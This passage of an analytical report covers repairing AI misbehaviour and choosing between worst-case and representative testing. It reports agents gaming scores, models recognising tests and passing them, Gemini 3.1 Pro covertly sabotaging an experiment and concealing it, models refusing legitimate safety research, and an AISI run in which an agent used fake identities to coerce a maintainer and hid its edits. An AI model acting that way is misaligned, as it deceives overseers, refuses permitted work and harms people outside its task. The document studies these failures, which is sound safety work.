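A developer can start repairing a failure before anyone knows how common it is. The developer can block the particular case, change the product around the model, train the model on similar scenarios, or train it on the principle it violated. Anthropic tried both kinds of training after its 2025 blackmail result and has published a lot about what worked.

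### Blocking the case or changing the product

The quickest repair is to add a filter without changing the model. In 2026 someone reported a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The report led to US export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

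Someone who tries often enough may still get through. The figure also covers only the technique that Anthropic knew about, so it is weak evidence about new ones.

Filters also block legitimate work. Montti (2026) pointed out this risk in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* when the model returned. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company kept the blocks on virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

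When one of these filters is triggered, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions, which still leaves up to 50,000 affected sessions in every million. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

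Changing the product can be just as quick. Meta did this when it gave teenagers a separate assistant. Anthropic dealt with most of the child-safety problems it found in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by rewriting the instructions the models receive on claude.ai, and planned to address the problems in training later. But a company that builds its own app on either model writes its own instructions, so its users may not benefit from the rewrite.

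Removing a permission is more reliable. An agent without email access can't send a threat by email, whatever it has learned. But the agent also becomes less useful, and the old behaviour may return as soon as someone restores the permission.

### Training on the scenario

Training a model on its own failures is an old idea. For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research trained a classifier to spot passages of fiction in which somebody gets hurt. People searched for injuries it missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. This doubled the time people needed to find another miss, from 13 to 26 minutes with a special search tool, but people could still find misses.

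Anthropic's more recent work shows that the success of a repair depends heavily on what the training examples contain. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the blackmail test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused to act unethically. The misbehaviour rate, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

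This is surprising, because every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test. The researchers then changed the explanations. While the model was writing its answers, they gave it extra instructions to think carefully about ethics and work openly within the rules, then removed these instructions before training. The AI in the transcripts still resisted, but now it explained why, and the rate fell to 3%.

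| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Misbehaviour rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, in larger quantity | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 0% to 1% |

However, training on scenarios like those in the test didn't improve results on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can keep a problem from showing up in the test without removing much of it.

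Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through such training before its release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the enlarged blackmail suite. Judged by that test alone, the repair looked nearly perfect, but Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on scenarios like those in the suite.

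### Training on the principle

To choose better training data, Kutasov and colleagues first worked out why the earlier models resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 was chats in which the model had no tools. They think a model in charge of an inbox therefore fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

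The most efficient repair tested was training on "difficult advice" data, in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude advises them on what to do. The advice follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave and why. Three million tokens of this data worked about as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated audits, so the gain extended beyond the three tests.

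Most of the drop in misbehaviour came from the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each answer, reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution, and then rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

Training one model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats made models improve slightly faster on the tests, even though the chats didn't require the tools.

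These results are encouraging, but the exact rates probably overstate how well the method works. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data on the same three tests, so the best version may have scored well partly by luck. Luck matters less for the difference between 22% and 1% than for the difference between 2% and 1%. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 is also weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because Anthropic changed much else between the two models. Teaching principles may not fix every failure, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

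### How a model can pass by recognising the test

Training on test-like scenarios can teach a model not to blackmail people, but it can also teach the model that emails revealing both an affair and an imminent shutdown are probably part of a test. Either lesson can produce a perfect score, but the second does not prevent blackmail in real use.

Anthropic found signs of the second lesson in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's researchers can link some patterns of activity inside a model to particular topics. As training went on, a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content became more active when the model read test-like scenarios. The model also said more often that it might be being tested.

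Researchers can check whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that recognition. They record the model's internal activity on text that implies a test and on text that implies real use, and take the difference as a "test" direction. They then push the model's activity away from that direction while it works on the scenario. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing such activity raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

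Much of the improvement therefore seems to have been real, since Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. In a broader set of tests, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 even with its recognition suppressed. Recognition also may not account for the whole rise to 7%. When Anthropic later suppressed random patterns in Claude Opus 4.5, misbehaviour in its automated audits also rose somewhat, so interfering with a model may make it behave worse whichever pattern is suppressed.

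Anthropic dropped the test-like scenarios from Opus 4.5's training, which at first seemed to help. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, the AI Security Institute found that an early version mentioned being tested in 17.1% of runs with reasoning switched on, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But by the end of training, Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic suspects that it made the model better at spotting tests by training it to consider why a user might be asking something, because "this is a test" is often a good answer. A repair based on reasoning can therefore have this side effect. But recognising tests seemed to matter less to Opus 4.5's behaviour. Suppressing this recognition left the rates of research sabotage and framing unchanged, and only slightly raised the blackmail rate.

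A similar problem affects deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about written rules before they act. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that the method substantially reduced scheming, but that some of the improvement came from models recognising tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a significant increase over earlier models in statements that the model is being tested.

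Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same repair, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Haiku 4.5 recognised the scenarios so often that Anthropic chose not to publish its full results when it released the model. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company wrote that it didn't trust the test to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

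### What a precise test makes possible

Repairs are much easier to develop when a test can score each attempt quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result with the others.

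The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the repair has closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model was honest in 60% of cases before the repair and 90% after it, the repair closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall.

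| Failure | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Caving in to users' mistaken beliefs | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many attempts, typically 150 to 200. But for all ten failures, the top-scoring methods also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. A selection of these methods also worked on larger models and reduced the failures in almost all of the Petri audits. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, much as Anthropic had found with its test-like scenarios.

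In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues checked that the repaired models could still do maths, answer knowledge questions and follow instructions, but not whether they refused more harmless requests. Refusing more requests in general would be an easy way to resist disguised harmful ones. They added that check in a later experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so this is weaker evidence that the repair would hold elsewhere.

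Some agents also tried to game the scores. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, based on three case studies at the organisation Arcadia Impact, is less reassuring. It describes agents that sometimes cheated brazenly and metrics that didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve.

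### Checking a repair

A reliable check of a repair starts with scenarios the developer held back from training. These should be different kinds of scenario from those used in training, because passing many versions of one plot is weak evidence that a model will handle other plots. The 52,000 prompts in Anthropic's suite were variations on a few core scenarios. If a tester picks three new kinds of scenario at random and the model passes all of them, it could still fail on up to 63% of all such kinds, at 95% confidence. Passing 30 kinds would lower that limit to about 10%.

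Held-back scenarios also lose their value with use. If a developer tries 20 repairs and keeps the one that does best on the held-back set, that set helped choose the repair and can no longer test it independently. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they relied on Petri for the final test.

The tester should then search for failures again, with at least as much effort as before. Rerunning the same scenario shows only whether the old route to failure still works. A useful measure from the Redwood study is how long people took to find another failure.

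The new simulations by Lynch and colleagues show why a fresh search matters. Claude Opus 4.6 belongs to the generation of models that never resorted to blackmail in the blackmail tests, but it still overstepped its authority in other ways. In the fraud scenario, it created or changed company records in ways that could hide evidence against the founder in 8 of 20 runs. In the scenario about a disputed training run, it interfered without permission in 13 of 20, though it told the team. The newer Opus 4.8 tampered with records in one run and interfered with training in five.

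A repair can also make a model refuse too much. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of a request on one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refuses to explain how a port scanner finds open connections on a network mostly hurts defenders, since an attacker can ask a more permissive model.

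Testers also need to look for new refusals of requests unrelated to the repair. The AI Security Institute found no sabotage by its early version of Opus 4.5, but the model often refused to help with safety research that it considered inappropriate, such as work on reducing models' autonomy. Sonnet 4.5 did the same, and nobody has shown that the blackmail repair caused these refusals. To measure how much a repair increases refusals, a developer can give the old and new models the same random sample of ordinary requests and compare the results. If a repair prevents 90 harmful answers per million messages but makes the model wrongly refuse another 0.5% of messages, it blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests per million. That might be worthwhile if the harmful answers would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but hardly if they were only mildly rude.

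Finally, the developer can compare failure rates in real use before and after the repair, as OpenAI did for its mental-health update. This takes a lot of data when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from one failure in 10,000 conversations to one in 20,000, a developer would need about 470,000 conversations from each period, even with a perfect judge. What users ask may also change between the two periods. Randomly assigning users to the old or new version during the same period would avoid this problem, but for a serious failure it would mean knowingly leaving some people with the faulty model.

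We can't learn much about blackmail by comparing real cases from before and after the repair. Anthropic knew of none before the repair, so finding none afterwards would not be evidence that it worked.

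## Whether rare failures in real use justify worst-case testing

The case for worst-case testing depends more on how severe a failure is, who chooses the inputs, and whether future conversations will resemble past ones than on how much people use AI systems. The most familiar argument is that people send these systems billions of messages, so even a rare failure will happen many times. This is true, but it is mainly a reason to measure real use.

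### The argument from volume

Anthropic writes of its disempowerment study that "even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people". If 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe potential for reality distortion, a million conversations would include about 770 cases. That is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but not to search for it with contrived scenarios, because a random sample of 3,900 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. Anthropic's sample of 1.5 million contained more than a thousand.

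Volume matters more when a sample misses the failure. Suppose a developer checks one conversation in every thousand. A failure that occurs 3,000 times in all traffic will appear three times in the sample on average, but there is a 5% chance that it won't appear at all. Thousands of users could then encounter a failure the developer never sees. Whether the developer should search for it depends on the harm it could cause. Finding 3,000 misspelt names wouldn't justify much expense, but finding 3,000 sets of working instructions for a dangerous weapon would, because the consequences would be disastrous.

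Another version of the argument appears in the 2025 blackmail study. Anthropic thought it unlikely that any of its exact scenarios would occur, but expected the risk of similar ones to grow as companies used agents more widely. That is plausible, but the size of the risk depends on how often such conditions arise, which nobody has measured. Suppose companies give agents a billion tasks, and agents resort to blackmail 96% of the time when the conditions resemble the test. If those conditions arise in one task in 10 million, there will be about 96 cases of blackmail. If they arise in one task in 10 billion, there will probably be none. The staged test provides the 96% but doesn't show which forecast is more likely.

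### Severe failures

Some failures are so severe that even one case in real use would be unacceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Waiting for evidence from real use would have meant releasing the models without those safeguards and risking the development of such a weapon.

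OpenAI developed deployment simulation to estimate ordinary failure rates, but still considers traditional tests better for "low prevalence but high severity risks". A simulation can estimate a failure's rate only if the failure appears often enough to count, while a worst-case test can create the dangerous situation directly.

Severity also affects how much evidence a developer should demand before acting. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers studying dangerous abilities should worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They recommend studies large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Behavioural scientists often settle for 80%, which means missing one real effect in five instead of one in 20.

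The reasoning can be put as a simple rule. If *p* is the chance that a danger is real, it is worth investigating when

*p* × cost of missing it > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

If missing the danger would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should investigate even when the probability that the danger is real is only about 0.1%.

This rule can justify too much, because anyone can imagine an enormously harmful outcome. A tester should at least be able to describe how the model's behaviour could plausibly lead to the harm, including what access the model would need and which people or safeguards would have to fail. Even when the potential harm is severe enough to justify testing, a tester who searches briefly and finds nothing has learned little, particularly if the model recognised the test.

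### Attackers who choose their inputs

An attacker chooses messages deliberately rather than drawing them at random from ordinary traffic. If one strange message gets dangerous help half the time, an attacker who knows it will need two attempts on average, even if no other user has ever sent it. A developer could sample a billion innocent conversations without learning anything about this attacker's chances. Records of real use can show how many people have tried something so far, but a developer can't use them to set an upper limit on how often someone will succeed next month.

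This is probably the clearest reason for worst-case testing, and it applies to common failures as well as rare ones. But a successful attack doesn't necessarily matter. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red teamers usually stop as soon as harmful content appears, without asking whether it would help anyone do harm. A frightening answer may contain only information that a web search would also find.

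They propose to measure "harmful capability uplift", the improvement in what people can do with the model compared with ordinary tools. Some participants attempt a safe substitute for the dangerous task with web search and other existing resources, others attempt it with the AI as well, and the AI also attempts it alone. The main measure is

*U* = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it

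A *U* of 1 means the AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. If nobody succeeds without the AI and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has made a new kind of attack possible.

The ratio *U* can be misleading. A rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.05% gives the same *U* as a rise from 10% to 50%, though the second would be much more alarming for the same number of attackers. *U* can also be infinite by chance. If the AI makes no difference, everyone has a 2.5% chance of success, and each group has 20 people, there is still a 24% chance that nobody succeeds without the AI and at least one person succeeds with it. Publishing both success rates alongside the ratio would address most of these problems.

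### New tools and permissions

Past traffic is also a poor guide when a developer gives a system new powers. If an agent has never been able to send email, the fact that it has never emailed a threat is not evidence that it won't once it can.

Testers can stage such situations before anyone grants the permission, but they have to choose how much to simulate. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers. Tools that only look things up may stay connected to real systems, while tools that change something return made-up responses in the right format. If an agent ordered a wrong transfer, testers would see the order, but not what the bank's real systems would have done with it. Nubank therefore combines simulation with evaluation with real customers.

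Releasing a system to a few monitored users can fill some of these gaps. This works well when mistakes, such as a wrong answer about opening hours, are easy to undo. For an agent that can delete a company's records, it makes sense to try worst-case scenarios in a simulation first.

### Vulnerable people

An average over all conversations can hide a high risk to a small group. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in users, such as an acute crisis, in about one interaction in 300. The worse these signs were, the more likely the conversation was to have the potential for disempowerment.

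If half of the severe reality-distortion cases involved these users, about 385 of the 770 cases in a million conversations would fall among roughly 3,300 conversations, a rate of 12%. The rate for everyone else would be about 0.04%. The overall rate of 0.08% would greatly understate the danger to someone in crisis.

Sampling can measure much of the harm that is concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, though people sometimes use such harm as an argument for worst-case tests. A developer can draw a separate random sample from conversations that show signs of crisis, and 3,300 conversations are plenty to measure a rate of 12%. Staged conversations add the chance to test a new model on a simulated person in crisis before a real one uses it.

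Worst-case tests can also catch failures that users don't complain about. Anthropic found that users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated those conversations favourably, while ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent messages it had written. A company that waited for bad ratings would therefore be slowest to notice the users who had adopted false beliefs.

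### Finding causes

Even when real use reveals a failure, studying it there is slow. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, collecting 100 examples takes about a billion conversations. A staged scenario that fails half the time produces 100 examples in about 200 runs. Nubank ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, so 200 runs at that speed would take less than 20 minutes. The tester can then change one detail and rerun the scenario, which nobody can do with past conversations from real users.

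Sharma and colleagues used real feedback to identify a possible cause of potentially disempowering conversations, and artificial prompts to check it. Users had given these conversations more thumbs-ups, so the researchers wondered whether training might reward disempowering answers too. They wrote prompts to test a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and helps to train assistants. The model sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

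This use of worst-case tests doesn't depend on the failure being severe or hard to sample. Its weakness is that the failure may have a different cause in the test than in real use. An agent might delete files in a test because its instructions conflict, but delete them in an office because it misread a folder name, so fixing how it handles conflicting instructions wouldn't prevent the deletions in the office.

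### The case against

Time spent on staged failures can't be used to reduce common ones. In ordinary ChatGPT use, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about one answer in 310. Most users would probably benefit more from fewer fabrications than from any improvement on the blackmail test. This is a strong reason not to neglect ordinary failures, but it doesn't show that there should be no worst-case testing.

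Critics also object to the headlines. Fortune's headline about the blackmail study began *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). It also mentioned the threat to the models, and the article quoted the researchers' warning that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm". Someone who saw only the headline could still easily conclude that a chatbot under pressure will nearly always turn to blackmail. That harms public understanding, but the remedy is to report the test conditions next to the number.

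A developer may also spend effort on repairs for situations that never arise, and the repaired model is worse for every user if it refuses reasonable requests more often. This objection is weaker when the repair improves behaviour generally. Anthropic's training on ethical advice reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, so it could be worthwhile even if no agent ever finds an incriminating email, whereas a filter that recognised only that email would be hard to justify.

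The most basic objection to worst-case testing is that its results don't show how likely failures are in real use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that the lack of data on how common and severe real cases are makes it hard for governments to respond proportionately. Defenders of worst-case tests should concede that this objection is correct. A company deciding whether to let agents send email without approval needs some idea of how often they will misuse it, and it can't get that from a 96% rate in a staged test.

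#### When the test itself does harm

Worst-case tests can also endanger people outside the laboratory. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. To test their full abilities, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

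In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

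The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped the runs within about an hour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that "you just don't test without monitoring". AISI has since promised monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access. The incident is a good argument for both measures, but it does not seem a good reason to leave this behaviour for somebody else to discover first.

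### Early warning

In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no real case of agentic misalignment. It presented the blackmail study as an early warning, intended to find the danger and develop protections before it caused harm. Less than eight months later, on 11 February 2026 according to the AI Incident Database, the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on the programmer who had rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues call the attack a "real-world warning sign" and describe it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

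Whether the incident bears out the warning depends on how specific the warning was. In the blackmail scenario, a model facing replacement threatened to reveal a secret. MJ Rathbun wasn't facing replacement and had no secret to reveal, and it published its accusations straight away. The incident therefore didn't fulfil the prediction that agents would blackmail executives to avoid being shut down. It probably did fulfil the prediction that an agent might try to harm someone who got in its way, but that prediction is much vaguer and so was more likely to come true.

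Part of Anthropic's advice fits the incident quite well. The company had recommended caution about giving models roles with minimal human oversight and access to sensitive information. MJ Rathbun's operator kept the agent away from personal data, but let it publish without review and told it to answer comments without asking first. Requiring a person to approve each post might have prevented the attack, whatever the agent's reasons for writing it.

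#### How much one incident should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem gives a rough way to think about this. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that staged failures foreshadow real ones and that they don't. If they do, suppose there is an 80% chance of a public report like this one within eight months. If they don't, suppose the chance is 20%. After the report, the probability that staged failures foreshadow real ones rises from 50% to

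0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

But reports can also come from hoaxes, or from people who secretly direct their agents. If these would produce such a report 40% of the time even when staged failures don't predict real ones, the answer falls to 67%. These inputs are invented, but they show why it matters whether MJ Rathbun acted alone. The victim puts the chance that it did at only 75%.

There is some doubt about whether the incident is authentic. If it is, it shows that an agent outside a laboratory can behave this way under fairly ordinary instructions. It doesn't show how often this happens, whether the agent acted for the same reason as the models in the blackmail study, or whether the early warning protected anyone.

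#### Looking at many incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues attempted a fairer test of early warnings by looking at many incidents. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside signs of trouble and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. One model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

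Researchers found several behaviours in real use that had previously been reported only from experiments. For example, coding agents bypassed protections against deleting files, and users lost important work. Finding several such behaviours is better evidence that experiments can give early warning than one famous case. They found no catastrophic incidents, and the highest score was an 8, for the MJ Rathbun incident.

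The total of 698 incidents includes behaviour that went against the user's wishes but wasn't hidden, which the researchers don't count as scheming. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. The scoring model agreed well with human reviewers on 52 test posts, but that is too few to rule out a small rate of false alarms. Before duplicates were removed, only 895 of the 183,420 posts scored 5 or more, so one false alarm in every 200 posts would be enough to produce them all.

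Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, so the increase is unlikely to come just from more people discussing the subject. It could still come from more people using agents, because these counts, like other lists of incidents, are not adjusted for the total amount of use.

A full record of early warnings would also include staged failures that never appear in real use. These are hard to score now, because a defender of the test can always say that the failure hasn't happened yet. Testers could make their warnings easier to score by stating which permissions would make the failure likely and by what date they expect a case in real use.

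### Failures that only one method found

Real use has revealed failures that testers hadn't thought to look for. One was GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues later reproduced just by replaying ordinary conversations. Nobody needed to put the model under pressure, because users were already asking it to do arithmetic.

In the disempowerment study, Anthropic found that users mostly asked the AI to decide for them, with questions like "what should I do?", and accepted the answer with little resistance. A tester asked to stage manipulation might well write a scenario in which the AI pushes a reluctant user towards a decision, and that test would miss most of these conversations.

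Worst-case tests have also found failures that real use hadn't revealed, including some that would be hard to notice there. In the staged sabotage case, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove certain patterns from another model, and it secretly replaced the file describing those patterns with one full of zeros. The experiment then ran normally and produced a report of success, but it changed nothing. A company that counted complaints about its real agents would have recorded this as a success. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the simulated project leader asked directly whether the summary had left out any changes.

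A failure seen only in tests could be caused by the test itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model's did. It covertly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a large difference.

The AISI incident falls between a test and real use, because the task was artificial but the people the agents approached were real. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the result was unsurprising: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Some prompts had also wrongly led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But in other runs, agents went outside the challenge even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended,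 and nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. Nobody had forbidden deception either, so it would be useful to repeat the test in a sealed environment with a clear prohibition.

Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The usual 95% confidence interval is 11% to 35%, but it assumes independent runs, and one agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

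Not finding a problem through worst-case testing or real use is weak evidence that the problem doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Problems in real use can also go unnoticed, for example when users are happy with harmful advice or agents report success.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

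The table lists the evidence a developer would need in some common situations. "Too rare to sample" means that a failure happens at a rate below the lowest the developer's sample can measure. For OpenAI's simulation, that lowest rate was about one in 200,000 messages.

| Severity | Who chooses the input | Measured rate | System | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Ordinary users | High enough to sample | Familiar | A random sample of real use, with staged tests only to find causes |
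| Mild | Ordinary users | Too rare to sample | Familiar | The upper limit from the sample is usually enough |
| Serious | Vulnerable users | Low on average, possibly high in the group | Familiar | A separate sample of the group's conversations, and staged conversations before each release |
| Severe | Ordinary users | Too rare to sample | Familiar | A worst-case search, and an estimate of how often the dangerous conditions arise |
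| Severe | Attackers | Any, including zero | Familiar or new | Worst-case tests that report the effort required, and a measure of how much the model helps |
| Unknown, possibly severe | Users, or an agent's surroundings | None, because there is no relevant traffic | New tools or permissions | Worst-case tests in a sealed environment, then a limited release with monitoring |

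## Dividing effort between worst-case and representative tests

Most developers face several of these situations at once but have only one testing budget. Software engineers debated how to divide such a budget long before chatbots existed, and one of their models helps show what a sensible division depends on.

### What each kind of test leaves behind

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared "debug testing", in which testers hunt for faults, with "operational testing", in which they draw inputs at the rates expected in use. These roughly correspond to worst-case and representative testing. Frankl and colleagues judged each method by how often the program would still fail in use after the testers had fixed everything they found, whereas earlier studies had often used the chance of finding at least one failure.

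In their model, a fault is a set of failing inputs that one repair removes. Users run into the fault at rate *q*, and each test has a chance *d* of finding it. The fault escapes *T* tests with probability (1 − *d*)^*T*, so

expected failure rate after repair = sum over all faults of *q* × (1 − *d*)^*T*

Representative tests find each fault as often as users do, so *d* equals *q*. In worst-case tests, *d* depends on how well the testers guess where the faults are.

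Suppose a model has two faults and the developer can run 1,000 tests. Fault A affects one message in 1,000, and fault B affects one in a million. The worst-case tests target B, so each has a 1% chance of finding B and a 0.01% chance of finding A. In the last column of the table, each failure from A counts as a loss of 1 and each from B as a loss of 10,000.

| Tests | Chance A survives | Chance B survives | Failure rate per message | Expected loss per message |
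|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 representative | 37% | 99.9% | 0.00037 | 0.0104 |
| 1,000 worst-case | 90% | 0.004% | 0.00090 | 0.0009 |
| 500 of each | 58% | 0.7% | 0.00058 | 0.00064 |

Representative tests leave the lowest failure rate because they usually find A, which causes nearly all the failures. They also leave by far the highest expected loss, because they almost never find B. With these numbers, worst-case testing alone leaves a smaller expected loss than representative testing alone once B is about 540 times as severe as A. Frankl and colleagues left severity out of their model but noted that one could apply the model separately to each severity level.

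An even split does better than either method alone because each method has diminishing returns. The next test reduces the expected loss by

severity × *q* × chance that the fault is still there × *d*

summed over the faults. At the start, a worst-case test is worth about 100 times as much as a representative one. After about 470 worst-case tests, B has probably gone and the two are worth the same. The best division is about 520 worst-case tests to 480 representative ones, which is hardly any better than an even split.

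### How rare most software faults are

Whether this example resembles real systems depends partly on how many faults are as rare as B. The best-known figures come from Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of failure reports for widely used IBM software. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarises his data for nine products. The table combines its eight groups into four.

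| Average time before a fault causes a failure | Share of faults fixed | Share of failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 to 5,000 years of use | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| 158 to 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 to 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| 1.58 to 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

More than 60% of the repairs therefore prevented less than 3% of the failures. Cobb and Mills calculated that representative testing lengthens the time between failures 21 times as effectively as testing every path through a program. Testing every path is as likely to find a rare fault as a common one. Cobb and Mills were promoting a development method built on representative testing, and their calculation ignores severity. If each failure in the top row were 100 times as severe as each of the others, that row would account for about three-quarters of the harm.

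Representative testing also can't find most of these faults. According to Ladkin (2005), even the best statistical testing can only find faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation, or about 11 years. Only the faults in the bottom row cause failures that often, and the others cause 46% of the failures. A chatbot developer can find rarer faults by sampling millions of conversations at once, but still faces a limit like the one in OpenAI's simulation.

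Language models are very different from IBM's programs, and their failures may be distributed quite differently. A developer could check by making the same kind of table for its own product.

### What the comparison assumes

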